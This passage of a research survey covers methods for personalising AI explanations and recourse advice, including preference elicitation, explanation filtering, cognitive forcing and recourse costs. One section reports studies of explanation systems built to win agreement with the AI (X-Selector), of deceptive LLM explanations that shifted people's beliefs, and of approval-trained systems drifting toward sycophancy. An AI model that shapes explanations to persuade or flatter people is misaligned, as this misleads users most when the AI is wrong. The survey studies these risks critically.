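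The result also depends on the units of measurement. If the system had measured length in words, A might have been (30, 2) and B (60, 0). The same update would then have changed the weight for length from −1 to −1 + 0.2 × 30 = 5, and the system would have started looking for the longest explanation.

### Thirty questions about Sudoku

*Preference Elicitation for Step-Wise Explanations in Logic Puzzles* (Foschini, Defresne and colleagues, 2025) applied this approach to explanations that solve a puzzle one deduction at a time. Each step derives a new number from known facts, such as the numbers already in a Sudoku, and rules, such as "each digit appears once in a row". There are usually many ways to derive the same number. In one of the paper's examples, one explanation uses four facts and three rules, and another uses eight facts and one rule. The second is easier to follow, but a solver that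 always gives the smallest explanation, which is a common default, would pick the first.

The features count different kinds of facts and rules, such as the row, column and block rules a step uses. Foschini and colleagues treat these counts as quantities to minimize, so the lowest score is best and the signs in the update are reversed.

Most of their work went into choosing better questions. In the version of the Choice Perceptron they started from, the first option is the explanation that scores best so far. The second should also score well but differ from the first, and the algorithm gives this difference less weight with every question. After a few questions, the second option is often a slightly worse version of the first, with one more fact and the same rules. Almost everyone would reject it, so the system learns nothing from the answer.

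Their own method, MACHOP (short for Multi-Armed CHOice Perceptron), requires the second option to beat the first on at least one feature. It also looks for pairs that differ in features that seem important or that it has rarely tested. Each feature gets a priority:

priority = *q* + 2 × √(ln *Q* / *N*).

*Q* is the number of pairs so far, and *N* is the number of those pairs that differed in this feature. *q* is the share of those *N* pairs in which the person picked the explanation with less of it. Suppose that after 20 questions, 16 pairs have differed in the number of facts, and the person picked the explanation with fewer facts in 12 of them. This feature's priority is 0.75 + 0.87 = 1.62. If only two pairs have differed in the number of column rules, and the person picked the explanation with fewer rules once, that feature's priority is 0.5 + 2.45 = 2.95. The next question will therefore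 put more emphasis on column rules, even though they have seemed less important so far.

MACHOP also solves the problem of units by dividing each feature by the larger of its two values in the pair. The lengths of A and B would become 0.5 and 1, whether the system counted words or sentences.

Foschini and colleagues first tested the methods on simulated users with hidden weights between 0.01 and 100. These users often had no preference when two explanations had similar scores, and they gave the wrong answer 10% of the time. Lower scores were better. After 100 questions, the Choice Perceptron's Sudoku explanations scored on average three times as high for these users as the best possible ones, and MACHOP's scored 1.4 times as high.

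Thirty people then answered up to 50 questions for each method. After 10, 30 and 50 questions, they compared each method's explanations of the 56 steps in a new Sudoku with the smallest explanations of those steps.

| Questions answered | Preferred MACHOP | Preferred the default to MACHOP | Preferred the Choice Perceptron | Preferred the default to the Choice Perceptron |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 25.2% | 52.2% | 16.2% | 63.3% |
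| 30 | 70.7% | 10.8% | 44.8% | 33.2% |
| 50 | 72.6% | 13.2% | 38.8% | 42.5% |

(In the remaining cases, people had no preference.)

After 30 questions, people preferred MACHOP's explanations to the default in 70.7% of cases, compared with 44.8% for the Choice Perceptron. But after 10 questions, they still preferred the default to either method's explanations, so a system that stopped there would have done better to keep the default. A loan officer could answer 30 questions over a few weeks of work, but an applicant who has been refused once probably won't answer 10.

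Choosing between a puzzle solver's steps is also much easier than choosing between explanations of a trained model's decision. Every candidate step is a valid proof, so the system can show people whichever they prefer without misleading them. Explanations of a trained model can differ in how faithful they are to the model. Suppose the officer likes short explanations, and the short ones leave out the lender's hidden rule about debts above 1.5. Each time he picks one, the update makes the system more likely to mislead him. The system therefore has to remove unfaithful candidates before it offers him a choice.

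Greco, Karolczak and colleagues (2026), in *PREF-XAI*, do something like this for neural networks that predict credit risk or which customers will leave. Their candidates are "if-then" rules, and they keep only those that agree with the network on every case in the data that they cover. They call this perfect fidelity, although such a rule could still disagree with the network on a new case. The user ranks a few rules, and the system looks for weights that reproduce the ranking. Many sets of weights usually fit, so one version of the method averages 10,000 of them. Greco and colleagues suggest asking people to rank 7 to 12 rules. They tested the method only on simulated users, whose preferences had exactly the mathematical form that the method assumes.

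One of Greco and colleagues' examples, on breast cancer data, shows that a system can predict someone's choices and still be wrong about the reasons. The simulated user cared about how many cases a rule covered (a weight of 0.114) and hardly at all about how strongly its conditions pointed to the diagnosis (0.003). The system learned a weight of 0 for coverage and 0.180 for strength, but it still identified the user's five favourite rules, including two that the user had never ranked. Greco and colleagues don't consider the wrong weights a problem, because the two measures usually rise and fall together. That is fair for such data, but the system would give bad advice on data where the measures diverge.

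### Leaving out what people find irrelevant

An older approach edits a single explanation. *Selective Explanations* (Lai, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) used a model that classified film reviews as positive or negative. LIME picked out the ten words that had most influenced each classification, which could include uninformative words such as "this" and "to". Participants marked the relevant words in ten reviews. A second, simpler model used these marks to predict which words they would find relevant in other reviews, and the display greyed out the rest.

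In the first experiment, with 118 people, those who got explanations filtered by their own personal filter found the AI more useful than people who saw the original explanations did. But they also found the task more demanding, and their accuracy did not improve significantly. People who gave input by agreeing or disagreeing with words that LIME had highlighted marked 52 different words as relevant on average, while those who had to come up with the words themselves marked only 11. Most of those 11 were positive, and these people's filters often greyed out useful words such as "best".

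The 161 people in the second experiment didn't mark any words. Those who got filtered explanations all had the same filter, based on the majority view of people in the first experiment. On randomly chosen reviews, the filter raised accuracy from 74.6% to 81.8% and lowered over-reliance from 44.4% to 31.5%. The model was wrong about half of these reviews, as in the house-price experiment, but here the benefit doesn't depend on that. The published figures imply that people also agreed with the model slightly more often when it was right (95% with the filter, 94% without).

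However, the shared filter did not help on the 20 fixed reviews from the first experiment, and Lai and colleagues never tried personal filters on random reviews. The gain is therefore evidence for removing words that almost everyone finds irrelevant, but it doesn't show that people decide better with explanations they personally prefer.

Filtering can also make an explanation less faithful. If the word "this" influenced the model's judgement, a reader who sees it in grey can tell that the model relied on a meaningless word, which is a reason to doubt the result. Lai and colleagues think the grey words may have helped people in this way. Hiding the words completely would simplify the display but remove this warning.

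The risk is greater with a loan. Suppose an attribution gives −2 for income, −3 for debt and −4 for the applicant's postcode. The loan officer thinks postcodes have nothing to do with repayment, so a filter that has learned his preferences hides the −4. The remaining numbers are correct, but he now believes that debt was the main reason for the refusal. This is the kind of rationalisation that critics of post-hoc explanation warn about, even though nobody meant to deceive him. An extra bar labelled "other factors: −4" would at least show him that something important is missing.

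When faithfulness is critical, as in debugging, Lai and colleagues recommend keeping the whole explanation and adding highlights. They also argue that the filter should depend on the user's goal. A developer looking for faults should see the features that people find surprising, which a relevance filter often removes.

### Asking, watching and guessing

The simplest way to learn someone's preferences is a survey or a settings menu. In *Towards Personalized Explanation of Robot Path Planning via User Feedback*, Boggess, Chen and Feng (2020) let 88 people choose how a system should explain a robot's route. They could set the level of detail, the vocabulary and which part of the route to explain. They could also choose whether the robot should take the shortest or the safest route, which is an outcome preference. If someone changes this preference, the system checks that they meant to and then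 plans a new route. The other settings change only the explanation.

At the end, 92% of participants said they preferred the personalised explanations to basic ones. But when they compared the two kinds on individual maps, they picked the personalised one only 57% of the time. They were more satisfied with the personalised explanations but did not feel they understood them better. People may have liked having the settings more than the explanations the settings produced.

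Ratings of actual explanations avoid this problem, but a system can't tell from a rating what to change. In a preliminary study, *ContextualSHAP* (2025) added text written by a language model to SHAP charts. Laypeople's average rating rose from 1.55 for the charts alone to 3.28 with text that took the context into account. Doctors rated every version highly and wanted the text to be short. Some people also rate everything higher than others do, so a 3 from one person may mean the same as a 4 from another. This doesn't matter if people choose between two explanations instead of rating them.

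Profiles based on averages can hide differences within a group. *ProfileXAI* (Corrales, Ferro Sánchez et al., 2025) describes a system that writes explanations for different types of user. Every type rated it positively on average, but those averages can't show whether a senior cardiologist and an overworked resident would like the same text.

A system can also learn from what people do, without any extra effort from them. *Transparent Adaptive Learning via Data-Centric Multimodal Explainable AI* (Mosleh, Devlin and Solaiman, 2025) proposes educational software that updates a student's profile as the student uses it, but does not test the idea. But behaviour is hard to interpret. A student who skips every chart may dislike charts, be in a hurry, or already understand the point.

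A language model can infer preferences from what someone writes. *Do LLMs Recognize Your Latent Preferences?* (2025) found that models can generally uncover preferences through conversation, but their success varied a lot between tasks. Another language model played the user in these tests, and real people may give less consistent hints.

*When to Ask a Question* (2026) describes a system that asks about some of a person's preferences and guesses the rest. Asking can make the result fit the person better, but each question bothers them. If 95% of loan officers want to see the threshold, the system should probably just show it, but if only half do, a question is more likely to be worthwhile. This calculation assumes that the system already knows how common each preference is, which the developers of a new system wouldn't know.

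People may also object to a system's guesses about them. *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?* (2026) showed people what a language model had inferred about them from their ChatGPT histories. Whether they found an inference acceptable depended on its content, how the system had produced it, whether the platform kept it, and who else received it. Some wanted to prevent certain inferences, and others wanted to correct them or limit their use. An applicant who asks the lender what a term means may welcome a simpler explanation, but she would have good reason to object if the lender recorded that she knows little about finance.

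### Preferences that change with the situation

All the methods that learn weights assume that a person's preferences stay the same from one explanation to the next, but Trapp, Sadeghi and Vogelsang (2025) found in *From Facts to Foils* that preferences often change. They showed 17 people six puzzling scenes in a smart home or office, such as a speaker playing for no obvious reason. Each person ranked a causal explanation, a counterfactual one and no explanation. In one scene, the causal explanation was that the lights were at 70% because only one person was in the room. The counterfactual was that they would have been at 100% if someone had connected a device to the projector.

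People showed no overall preference between causal and counterfactual explanations. They tended to prefer causal explanations under time pressure, and counterfactuals when they wanted to change the situation and the explanation told them how. They rated causal explanations much easier to read (4.24 compared with 2.94) but rated the content of counterfactuals slightly higher (3.65 compared with 3.53). The researchers recruited a small sample through personal contacts. Causal explanations did best in the first two scenes, so people may have preferred them partly because the task was still new.

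If someone likes counterfactuals except when in a hurry, a single weight for "counterfactual" would fall between the two preferences and be wrong in both situations. Dragone and colleagues' method lets features depend on the context, so a system could learn one weight for busy moments and another for quiet ones. But ten features in four situations would need 40 weights, and MACHOP needed more than ten questions to beat the default even without context-dependent features.

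Preferences can also change over time. In the robot study, 53 of the 88 people changed their settings at least once over nine examples. Suppose the loan officer has learned the technical terms after a year in the job. The system shows him A and B again, and this time he picks A. The update takes the weights from (−0.4, −1.4) back to (−1, −1), which cancels the effect of his earlier choice. If he had made thirty choices before he learned the terms, the system could keep avoiding technical terms for a long time.

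A larger step size would help the system adapt faster, but it would also make it overreact whenever the officer clicked on the wrong explanation. Some other methods keep only the weights that fit every answer, and Dragone and colleagues point out that these methods fail when answers contradict each other. The system can't tell from one unexpected choice whether the officer changed his mind, made a mistake or was in a hurry. It could ask him, but he would then have one more question to answer.

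## Do people do better with the explanations they prefer?

A system may learn which explanations the loan officer likes, but his preference alone doesn't justify showing them to him. Researchers sometimes count preference as success. In *Informative Semi-Factuals for XAI*, Aryal and Keane (2026) worked on "even if" explanations, such as telling a borrower that he would still get the loan even if he asked for $65,000. Their method adds the reason, such as a good enough credit score, and people in their user studies preferred the longer version. Their preference doesn't show whether they would borrow more sensibly. The personal filters of Lai and colleagues made the AI seem more useful but did not significantly improve accuracy.

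### Sentences, maps and trees

Silva, Schrum and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Balancing Preference and Performance through Adaptive Personalized Explainability*, tested directly whether people do best with the form of explanation they prefer. Participants steered a simulated self-driving car through a small city. At every junction, the car suggested a direction and explained why, and the participant chose where to go. Wrong turns led to a roadblock or a much longer route. About 30% of the suggestions pointed the opposite way from the best route. The researchers had taught participants beforehand to spot these suggestions by their explanations, which mentioned something irrelevant, such as the weather or the president's motorcade.

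The explanation was a sentence, a picture of the road with the important parts coloured in, or a decision tree with the path to the suggestion highlighted. In the first study, 30 people made three trips with each form. They liked sentences best, pictures second and trees least. They also accepted bad advice less often with sentences than with pictures. Trees took longest to read, but people made fewer consecutive mistakes with them, perhaps because a tree made it easier to see what they had just missed.

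On average, then, the most popular form was also a good one, so a designer who had to pick one form for everybody could have gone by popularity. But when Silva and colleagues grouped participants by their favourite form, they found no sign that people did best with their own favourite. For example, those who liked the coloured pictures most did not do best with them. This was not a strong test, because sentences were so popular that the other groups were probably small.

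### When to overrule a preference

In the second study, with 60 people, the system chose the form at each junction. It kept two records for each person: how often she took a wrong turn with each form, and how often she said that she didn't want to see that form again. It then turned each record into a set of probabilities. For every form, it calculated

bad outcomes × (all outcomes ÷ good outcomes),

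and divided the result by the number of forms that had produced any bad outcomes. The higher this number *b*, the less often the form should come up, so each form's probability is proportional to e^(−*b*).

Suppose a driver has seen each form ten times. She took four wrong turns with pictures, so *b* is 4 × (10 ÷ 6) ÷ 3 = 2.2. The same calculation for the other forms, and for her requests to stop, gives these probabilities:

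| Form | Wrong turns | Probability by performance | Requests to stop | Probability by preference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence | 1 | 56% | 4 | 9% |
| Tree | 2 | 35% | 2 | 35% |
| Picture | 4 | 9% | 1 | 56% |

She likes pictures but does best with sentences. The balancing rule mixes the two columns:

probability of showing a form = λ × probability by preference + (1 − λ) × probability by performance.

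The weight λ depends on how likely she is to make a mistake. A neural network predicts which way she will turn. If it predicts the best direction, λ is the probability it gives to that direction. If it predicts a wrong turn, λ is 1 minus the probability of that turn.

If the network gives an 80% probability that she will go the right way, λ is 0.8, and she gets a picture with a probability of 0.8 × 56% + 0.2 × 9% = 47% and a sentence with a probability of 18%. If it gives an 80% probability that she will go the wrong way, λ is 0.2 and the two probabilities are swapped. She is therefore more likely to get the picture, which she prefers, when she would probably be right anyway, and the sentence, which works better for her, when she would probably go wrong.

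The rule can give her preferences too much weight when the network is unsure. Suppose it assigns 40% to one wrong direction, 35% to the best one and 25% to another wrong one. Its most likely prediction is a wrong turn, so λ is 1 − 0.4 = 0.6, and her preferences outweigh her performance even though she has a 65% chance of making a mistake. Setting λ to the probability of the best direction, here 0.35, would avoid this.

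Each participant tried the balancing rule and one alternative, which for twelve people was a system that followed only their preferences. With the preference-only system, they accepted significantly more wrong advice and took longer routes, but rated the explanations better during the drive. Afterwards, they seemed to think this system had suited their preferences less well than the balancing system, though the difference was not significant (*p* = 0.117). If the difference is real, people judged the system in hindsight by how well the trip had gone.

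Balancing also led people to accept wrong advice less often than choosing the form at random did. But when 24 people compared it with a system that considered only their performance, mistakes and ratings did not differ significantly. So the study gives a reason not to follow preferences alone, but no evidence that giving them some weight helps. Silva and colleagues also found no significant difference between balancing and always using sentences. They conclude that balancing will do no worse than the best single form in a new setting, but a test with twelve people in one simulator is not enough to establish that.

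The setting was also unusually favourable to the method. The researchers wrote all the explanations by hand, most participants were university students, and anyone who remembered the rule could spot bad advice. Most importantly, the system had to know the best turn, both to record mistakes and to set λ. A satnav might provide this in a real car, but a lender doesn't know whether an applicant will repay, and the loan officer would have no need for advice if it did.

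### Making people think first

Cognitive forcing makes a system less convenient so that people think before they accept its advice. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, showed 199 people pictures of meals and asked them to find the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and swap it for one with less but a similar flavour. A simulated AI found the right ingredient 75% of the time. Two ordinary designs showed its suggestion and explanation immediately. Three forcing designs made people click to see the suggestion, wait 30 seconds for it, or decide for themselves first and then reconsider.

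When the AI picked the wrong ingredient to remove, people followed it 64% of the time with the ordinary designs and 48% of the time with the forcing designs. They found the right ingredient 8% of the time with the ordinary designs and 27% of the time with the forcing designs. That is a large improvement, but people who had no AI found it 49% of the time.

Across all the meals, the two kinds of design scored almost the same on this step (56% and 57%). The averages imply that forcing made people worse at using good advice, since they were right about 67% of the time when the AI was right, compared with about 72% with the ordinary designs. A loan officer whose bank loses far more on a default than it earns on a good loan might accept this trade-off if the AI's typical error is to approve too many loans.

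The average ratings in this experiment don't clearly show that people dislike the designs that help them, although the paper's abstract says they do and researchers often cite the experiment as evidence of it. When asked whether they would like to use the system often, people gave the ordinary designs 3.78 out of 5 and the forcing designs 3.62, which is not a significant difference. They gave working without AI 3.13. They did find the forcing designs more complex. The evidence for a trade-off is mainly that people who liked and trusted the system more did worse when it was wrong. But people who trust an AI for any reason will tend both to rate it highly and to follow its wrong advice, so these correlations don't show that the design caused the dislike.

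Forcing may also suit some people better than others. When the AI was wrong, only people who enjoy mental effort did significantly better with forcing on the complete task, which included choosing the replacement. On the first step alone, people who enjoy mental effort and people who don't improved by similar amounts.

### Choosing explanations by their effect

If neither popularity nor personal taste reliably picks the most helpful explanation, a system can try to learn from results which ones help. Feng and Boyd-Graber (2022), in *Learning to Explain Selectively*, did this for a quiz in which players interrupt a question as soon as they know the answer. An AI suggested answers throughout, and a second program selected which explanations to show with them, such as highlighted words in the question, similar past questions or a list of alternative answers. Before each question, the second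 program estimated how every combination of explanations would affect that player's score. It usually showed the combination with the best estimate, but sometimes showed others to gather more data.

Twenty quiz enthusiasts played a tournament of 144 questions. Those who saw explanations chosen by the program did better than those who saw every explanation, and better than the AI playing alone. Twenty less experienced players answered 60 questions each. For them, the program's choices were only slightly better than showing everything, and with five conditions there were only about four players in each. The program also took about 60 questions to settle on what helped the enthusiasts. At first it favoured the list of alternatives, which may be the easiest explanation to read, and only later the highlighted words.

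Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Optimizing Human-Centric Objectives in AI-Assisted Decision-Making With Offline Reinforcement Learning*, let the system vary the amount of help as well. People had to choose the better of two exercise plans for a fictional person. For each choice, the system could offer nothing, an explanation without a recommendation, both, or both on request. It learned from 142 earlier participants which kind of help had worked in which situation. What counted as working depended on a formula:

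reward = (1 − λ) × (right answer now) + λ × (right answer later, without help).

This λ has a different role from the one in the driving study. It balances deciding well against learning, and a bank could set it higher for a trainee than for an experienced officer. Neither formula includes outcome preferences. All wrong turns count equally, as do all wrong exercise plans, whereas wrongly refusing a loan and wrongly approving one harm different people by different amounts.

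In experiments with 316 and 964 people, the version that aimed only at right answers beat the usual practice of always showing a recommendation with an explanation. In the second experiment, people who don't much enjoy mental effort were right 77% of the time with it, while the AI alone was right 73% of the time. However, the system had data on which of the AI's recommendations were wrong, and mostly withheld those. Buçinca and colleagues call access to such data unrealistic. With only two plans to choose from, the system could have used it to recommend the other plan whenever the AI was wrong. A real system would have to estimate its own uncertainty, and the gains would probably shrink.

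Learning was harder to improve. The version that aimed at learning never did significantly better than always showing the recommendation and explanation. It did better than the version that aimed at accuracy only among people who don't enjoy mental effort, and only in the first experiment.

The help people like can also be the help that works best for them, as in the first experiment, but designers have to check. People who enjoy mental effort did best with the accuracy version and trusted it significantly more than the usual kind of help. The others got more from the learning version and trusted it more. Within this second group, people who learned more also enjoyed the task more.

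### When the effect is persuasion

If a system chooses explanations by their effect, someone must also decide which effect it should aim for. *User Decision Guidance with Selective Explanation Presentation from Explainable-AI* (2024) describes X-Selector, which advises people who trade shares in an experiment. It predicts how different combinations of explanations will change a person's trades, and shows the combination that should bring those trades closest to the AI's suggestion. When the price dropped steeply around day 16, a simpler method showed explanations for a falling price, while X-Selector also showed explanations for an unchanged price. X-Selector's mixture may have led people to sell more. People's trades moved towards the AI's suggestions, but their results did not improve in the scenario where the AI was often wrong.

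This is recommendation-driven support that uses a model of what will convince the person. The calculation is much like the one in the quiz, except that X-Selector is designed to produce agreement with the AI rather than a good result. These goals conflict when the AI is wrong, which is when the person most needs an explanation that exposes the mistake.

Language models can be quite effective at such persuasion. In *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs*, Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2025) asked 589 people to rate 20 news headlines from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true). After each rating, an AI said whether the headline was true, and people could revise their rating. About half of the AI's verdicts were wrong. One group saw only the verdict, and the other also saw an explanation by GPT-3, a model far weaker than today's.

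In the 2024 preprint *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI*, by Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, wrong verdicts alone raised belief in false headlines by 0.71 points and lowered belief in true ones by 1.72. Adding a deceptive explanation raised belief in false headlines by another 0.32 points and lowered belief in true ones by another 0.72. After a deceptive explanation, people who said they knew the topic well believed false headlines slightly more than others did.

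Deceptive explanations also changed people's ratings more than honest ones did. This comparison was not planned in advance, and the difference may arise because someone who already leans towards the truth has less room to move towards it than away from it. People paid some attention to content, since explanations raised belief in false headlines less when those explanations, even if true, would not have supported the verdict.

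*When AI Persuades* (Fan, Zhang and Yuan, 2026) found that people trusted misleading explanations of wrong answers almost as much as ordinary explanations of right ones. These explanations justified claims about the world and did not describe how a model had reached its answer, so they are closer to a lender's refusal letter than to a SHAP chart. Still, a system that learned from people's approval would get almost no signal from such trust ratings in favour of honest explanations.

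An explanation system could learn to flatter people without anyone intending it. Developers train language models partly on people's judgements of their answers, and Danry and colleagues note that this may reward sycophancy, the tendency to give answers that match users' beliefs over true ones. Their experiment did not test this, because they deliberately asked for deceptive explanations.

The same thing could happen with the method that learns from choices between two explanations. Suppose one feature is whether an explanation supports the loan officer's first decision (1 if it does, 0 if it doesn't), and he picks the supportive explanation ten times. With a step size of 0.2, the weight for this feature rises from 0 to 2. If each extra sentence lowers an explanation's score by 0.4 points, the system will rank a supportive explanation above an unsupportive one that is four sentences shorter.

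Removing unfaithful candidate explanations first does not solve this, because a list of the features that counted against the applicant and a list of those that counted for her can both be faithful to the model. An officer who mostly sees the list that agrees with him will probably catch fewer of his own mistakes. It would be safer to let him choose only between explanations that give the same reasons in different wording or layouts.

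### The case for giving people what they ask for

An explanation can't help someone who doesn't read it. *Toward Personalized XAI* (2019) reports a study of a tutoring program that offered to explain its hints. Of the 30 students who could open the explanations, six never did. Some students said they didn't want the hints in the first place, and one preferred to "just skip and continue my job". The driving study could hardly have detected this problem, because an explanation appeared at every junction and the participants had come to the laboratory to look at explanations.

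In *Not All Explanations Are Sought*, Beretta and Rinzivillo (2026) use an account by the psychologist Tali Sharot and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein to describe when people want an explanation at all. In this account, people ask whether a piece of information will help them act, how it will make them feel, and whether it will help them understand something they care about. Each answer can attract them to the information, put them off or leave them indifferent.

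People can get all three answers wrong. Someone may keep asking a forecasting system why it predicts a bad result because she thinks the explanation will help her prevent that result, even though nothing she does can change it. She may skip the "limitations" section of a financial plan because it makes her anxious. Or she may think she already knows how a system works because she has used it for weeks. The paper presents no new data, so these are hypotheses. But they give some reason to expect that people won't read explanations they don't want, and to doubt that people want the explanations they need. An applicant who asks for the shortest possible explanation may be busy, or she may dread what she would learn from a longer one.

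The other objection is moral. Overruling someone's request for her own good is paternalistic, and people usually want a strong reason before they accept that from a doctor, let alone from software. A preference can also reflect information that the system lacks. A person with dyslexia has a reason to ask for charts instead of text, but that reason may take a long time to show up in her record of mistakes. "Doing better" also depends on who chooses the measure. If the designer measures speed but the user cares about understanding, a system that overrules her to improve performance replaces her goal with the designer's.

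The weight of this objection depends on who is harmed by a mistake. If the loan officer prefers explanations that lead him to refuse good applicants, the harm falls on them, so his bank can reasonably insist on a different form of explanation, just as it can insist on a checklist. This isn't paternalism, because it protects people other than him. But if an applicant reading about her own refusal prefers a bar chart that she understands less well than a sentence, the choice is hers, because she is the one who mostly loses by it.

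Even then, instead of obeying the driver in the example or quietly overruling her, a system could tell her that she took four wrong turns with pictures and only one with sentences, and ask whether she wants to switch. She didn't know this when she asked for pictures. Many people who like one form of explanation also want to avoid mistakes, and may care more about avoiding mistakes once they know that the two conflict. Asking her would respect her preference without assuming that it was fully informed. Silva and colleagues did not test this option.

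## What must an explanation contain for someone who wants to change or contest a decision?

For a refused loan applicant, the format of an explanation matters less than what it helps her do. If she wants the loan, she needs recourse, which is a set of changes that would get her a different decision. If she thinks the lender was wrong to refuse her, she needs grounds for an objection, which a list of things to change about herself won't provide.

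### Cheapest for whom?

Computer scientists treat recourse as an optimisation problem: among all the changes that would flip the decision, find the one that costs the person least. De Toni, Viappiani and colleagues (2022), in *Personalized Algorithmic Recourse with Preference Elicitation*, write it roughly as

minimise C(plan | *w*), provided that the model approves the applicant after the plan.

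A plan is a series of actions, each of which changes one feature. C is the effort the plan requires of her, and *w* is a set of weights for how much she minds changing each feature. These weights are part of her outcome preferences. The lender can run the model to find out which plans work, but neither the model nor her application contains *w*.

In the loan example, a plan raises her income by *a* and cuts her debt by *b*, where 2*a* + 3*b* ≥ 2. It costs her

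(weight on income × *a*) + (weight on debt × *b*).

A system that sets both weights to 1 looks for the smallest change. Cutting her debt by 0.67 then counts as 0.67 and raising her income by 1 counts as 1, so the system advises her to pay off €6,700. But suppose she is the nurse without savings, whose weight on debt is 4. For her, paying off that debt counts as 4 × 0.67 = 2.67, while earning €10,000 more still counts as 1. De Toni and colleagues call the difference between the totals for the plan she gets and her ideal plan, here 1.67, her *regret*.

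The best plan depends on her limits as well as her weights. If she can only find shifts worth €5,000 a year, she also has to pay off about €3,300 of debt. The weighted total for that plan is 0.5 + 4 × 0.33 = 1.83, the lowest she can reach. A system that didn't account for this limit would recommend more shifts than she can find.

### Learning what a change costs her

De Toni and colleagues describe a system that advises a borrower to cut monthly expenses, although the expenses are high because of an illness. Nobody could have learned about the illness from the bank's profile. Some earlier methods asked people to rate numerically how difficult every action would be for them, which few can do. Others asked them to choose from a large pool of plans, which might not include one they could easily carry out.

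The PEAR method starts from a *prior*, an estimate of how the weights vary across people. It shows the person two to four plans that would all work, and she chooses the one she prefers. The method then updates its estimate and repeats the process.

Suppose the system assumes that everyone's weight on income is 1, and that the weight on debt is 1 for 90% of applicants and 4 for the other 10%. The average weight on debt is 1.3, so the expected cost of paying off €6,700 is 0.87. That is less than 1, so the system would advise it. First, though, it asks the applicant whether she would rather pay off the debt or earn €10,000 more. PEAR allows for people sometimes picking the plan that is worse for them. With two plans, its choice model is the Bradley-Terry model again, with lower costs in place of higher scores. It gives a 42% probability that she picks income if her weight on debt is 1, and 84%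 if it is 4. She picks income. By Bayes' rule, the probability that her weight is 4 rises from 10% to

(0.1 × 0.84) / (0.1 × 0.84 + 0.9 × 0.42) = 18%.

After one answer, the average weight is now 1.55 and the expected cost of paying off the debt is 1.03, which is just enough for the system to change its advice to earning more.

PEAR chooses which plans to show so that the person's favourite among them is likely to take little effort. Showing two versions of the debt plan would leave the expected effort at about 0.87. Showing the debt plan and the income plan lowers it to 0.70, because nine in ten people can take the debt plan at an effort of 0.67 and the remaining one in ten can take the income plan at an effort of 1. Each question therefore offers the applicant useful options while the system learns her preferences, and she can stop as soon as she sees a plan she likes. This might make an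 applicant willing to answer ten questions about how to get the loan, even if she wouldn't answer ten about the style of an explanation.

The order of the actions in a plan can also change its total cost. In one of the paper's numerical examples, the first action has a cost of 1 and the second has a cost of 1.5 on its own. Taking the first action raises the cost of the second, so the total is 3.5 in that order and 2.5 in reverse. An earlier action can also lower the cost of a later one, as when a degree makes a better-paid job easier to get.

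The 2022 tests used simulated people and two datasets, one on credit and one on income. De Toni and colleagues scaled regret so that 1 meant a plan based on average weights and 0 meant a plan based on the person's true weights. After ten questions, regret was between 0.09 and 0.40 on the income data and between 0.15 and 0.45 on the credit data. It was lowest when the simulated people saw four plans at a time and always picked the one that was easiest for them, and highest when they saw two and sometimes picked the harder one.

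Total costs fell less than regret did. Compared with a similar method that asks no questions, PEAR produced plans with 49% lower costs on the income data and 38% lower costs on the credit data. (The paper describes the reduction as "up to" 50% in one place and "at least" 50% in another.) These averages leave out people for whom PEAR found no plan. Among the refused credit applicants with the lowest scores, it found one for only 58%. The rest would be better off being told that no plan was found than receiving one that doesn't work.

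Even after ten answers, some of a person's costs will still be uncertain. *Cost-Adaptive Recourse Recommendation by Adaptive Preference Elicitation* (2024) therefore considers all the costs that are consistent with the answers, instead of a single best estimate. If the applicant's weight on debt could be either 1 or 4, paying off the debt might cost her 2.67, while earning more costs her 1 in either case, so a cautious system would advise earning more. The paper's evaluation was also purely numerical.

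### Letting her say it herself

*GAM Coach* (2023) takes a more direct approach, with a browser tool in which people state their preferences and limits and then adjust the plan until it suits them. The applicant might enter that she can earn at most €5,000 more and pay off at most €4,000. The tool could then propose that she earn €5,000 more and pay off €3,300. If she says that her debt can't change at all, no plan fits her limits, and she has to decide which one to relax. Unlike PEAR, the tool was tested with real users from the start, in an online study.

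*Exploiting Preference Elicitation in Interactive and User-centered Algorithmic Recourse* (2024) describes an interface in which people can express preferences only about the features that the algorithm selects as most informative. This saves effort, but an applicant who knows that her hours will double in March can't mention it unless one of the questions happens to be about income. That one fact may be more useful than several choices between plans.

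Both approaches require her to reveal things a lender could hold against her, such as an illness or a lack of savings. A tool in her own browser could at least work out the plan without sending her answers to the bank.

### Do people have such costs?

Choudhury, Leicht and colleagues (2025), in *Designing User-Centric Metrics for Evaluation of Counterfactual Explanations*, tested measures of how hard each change is for a particular person, using participants who imagined that a lender had refused them credit. The usual measure of a plan's size divides each change by the range of that feature and adds up the results. This scaling alone can determine the advice. Suppose an applicant could get the credit by earning €10,000 more or owing €6,700 less. If incomes vary by €100,000 and debts by €40,000, the first change is 10% of its range and the second is 17%. Earning more therefore counts as the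 smaller change, although nobody has asked her which would be easier.

In a pilot study, 20 online workers chose between two plans in each of 20 scenarios. The researchers had weighted each feature by how hard they thought it was to change, and they selected pairs of plans on which this weighted measure disagreed with the usual one. Participants chose the plan that the usual measure favoured about 64% of the time, so adding the researchers' weights made the measure worse at predicting their choices. Participants also disagreed with each other about how they felt about changing the five features. One ranked credit score second and another ranked it last.

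The researchers then recruited 43 adults in the United States, partly through university mailing lists and personal contacts, and 41 completed two interviews of about an hour each. In the first, participants made 25 choices between plans, which the researchers used to estimate each person's weights. In the second, participants saw 15 new pairs. In each pair, one plan was smaller by the usual measure and the other was better by the person's own weights. Participants chose the plan that was better by their own weights 80% of the time, and only two people mostly chose the smaller plan.

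The interviewers also looked for limits by increasing a change step by step until the participant refused it. One wouldn't consider any plan that required a credit score above 780, because that would take years of punctual payments. Another ruled out raising their income by more than 20%, which would have meant changing jobs. Rounding the figures made no difference, as participants chose "$5,500" over "$5,257.29" about half the time. Some said they cared about getting better numbers rather than nicer-looking ones.

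Choudhury and colleagues used these results to build a model called AWP ("acceptability and weighted proximity"). It discards every plan that exceeds any of the person's limits, then predicts that she will choose the remaining plan that requires the least change, by her own weights. It was right in 27 of 32 cases (84%).

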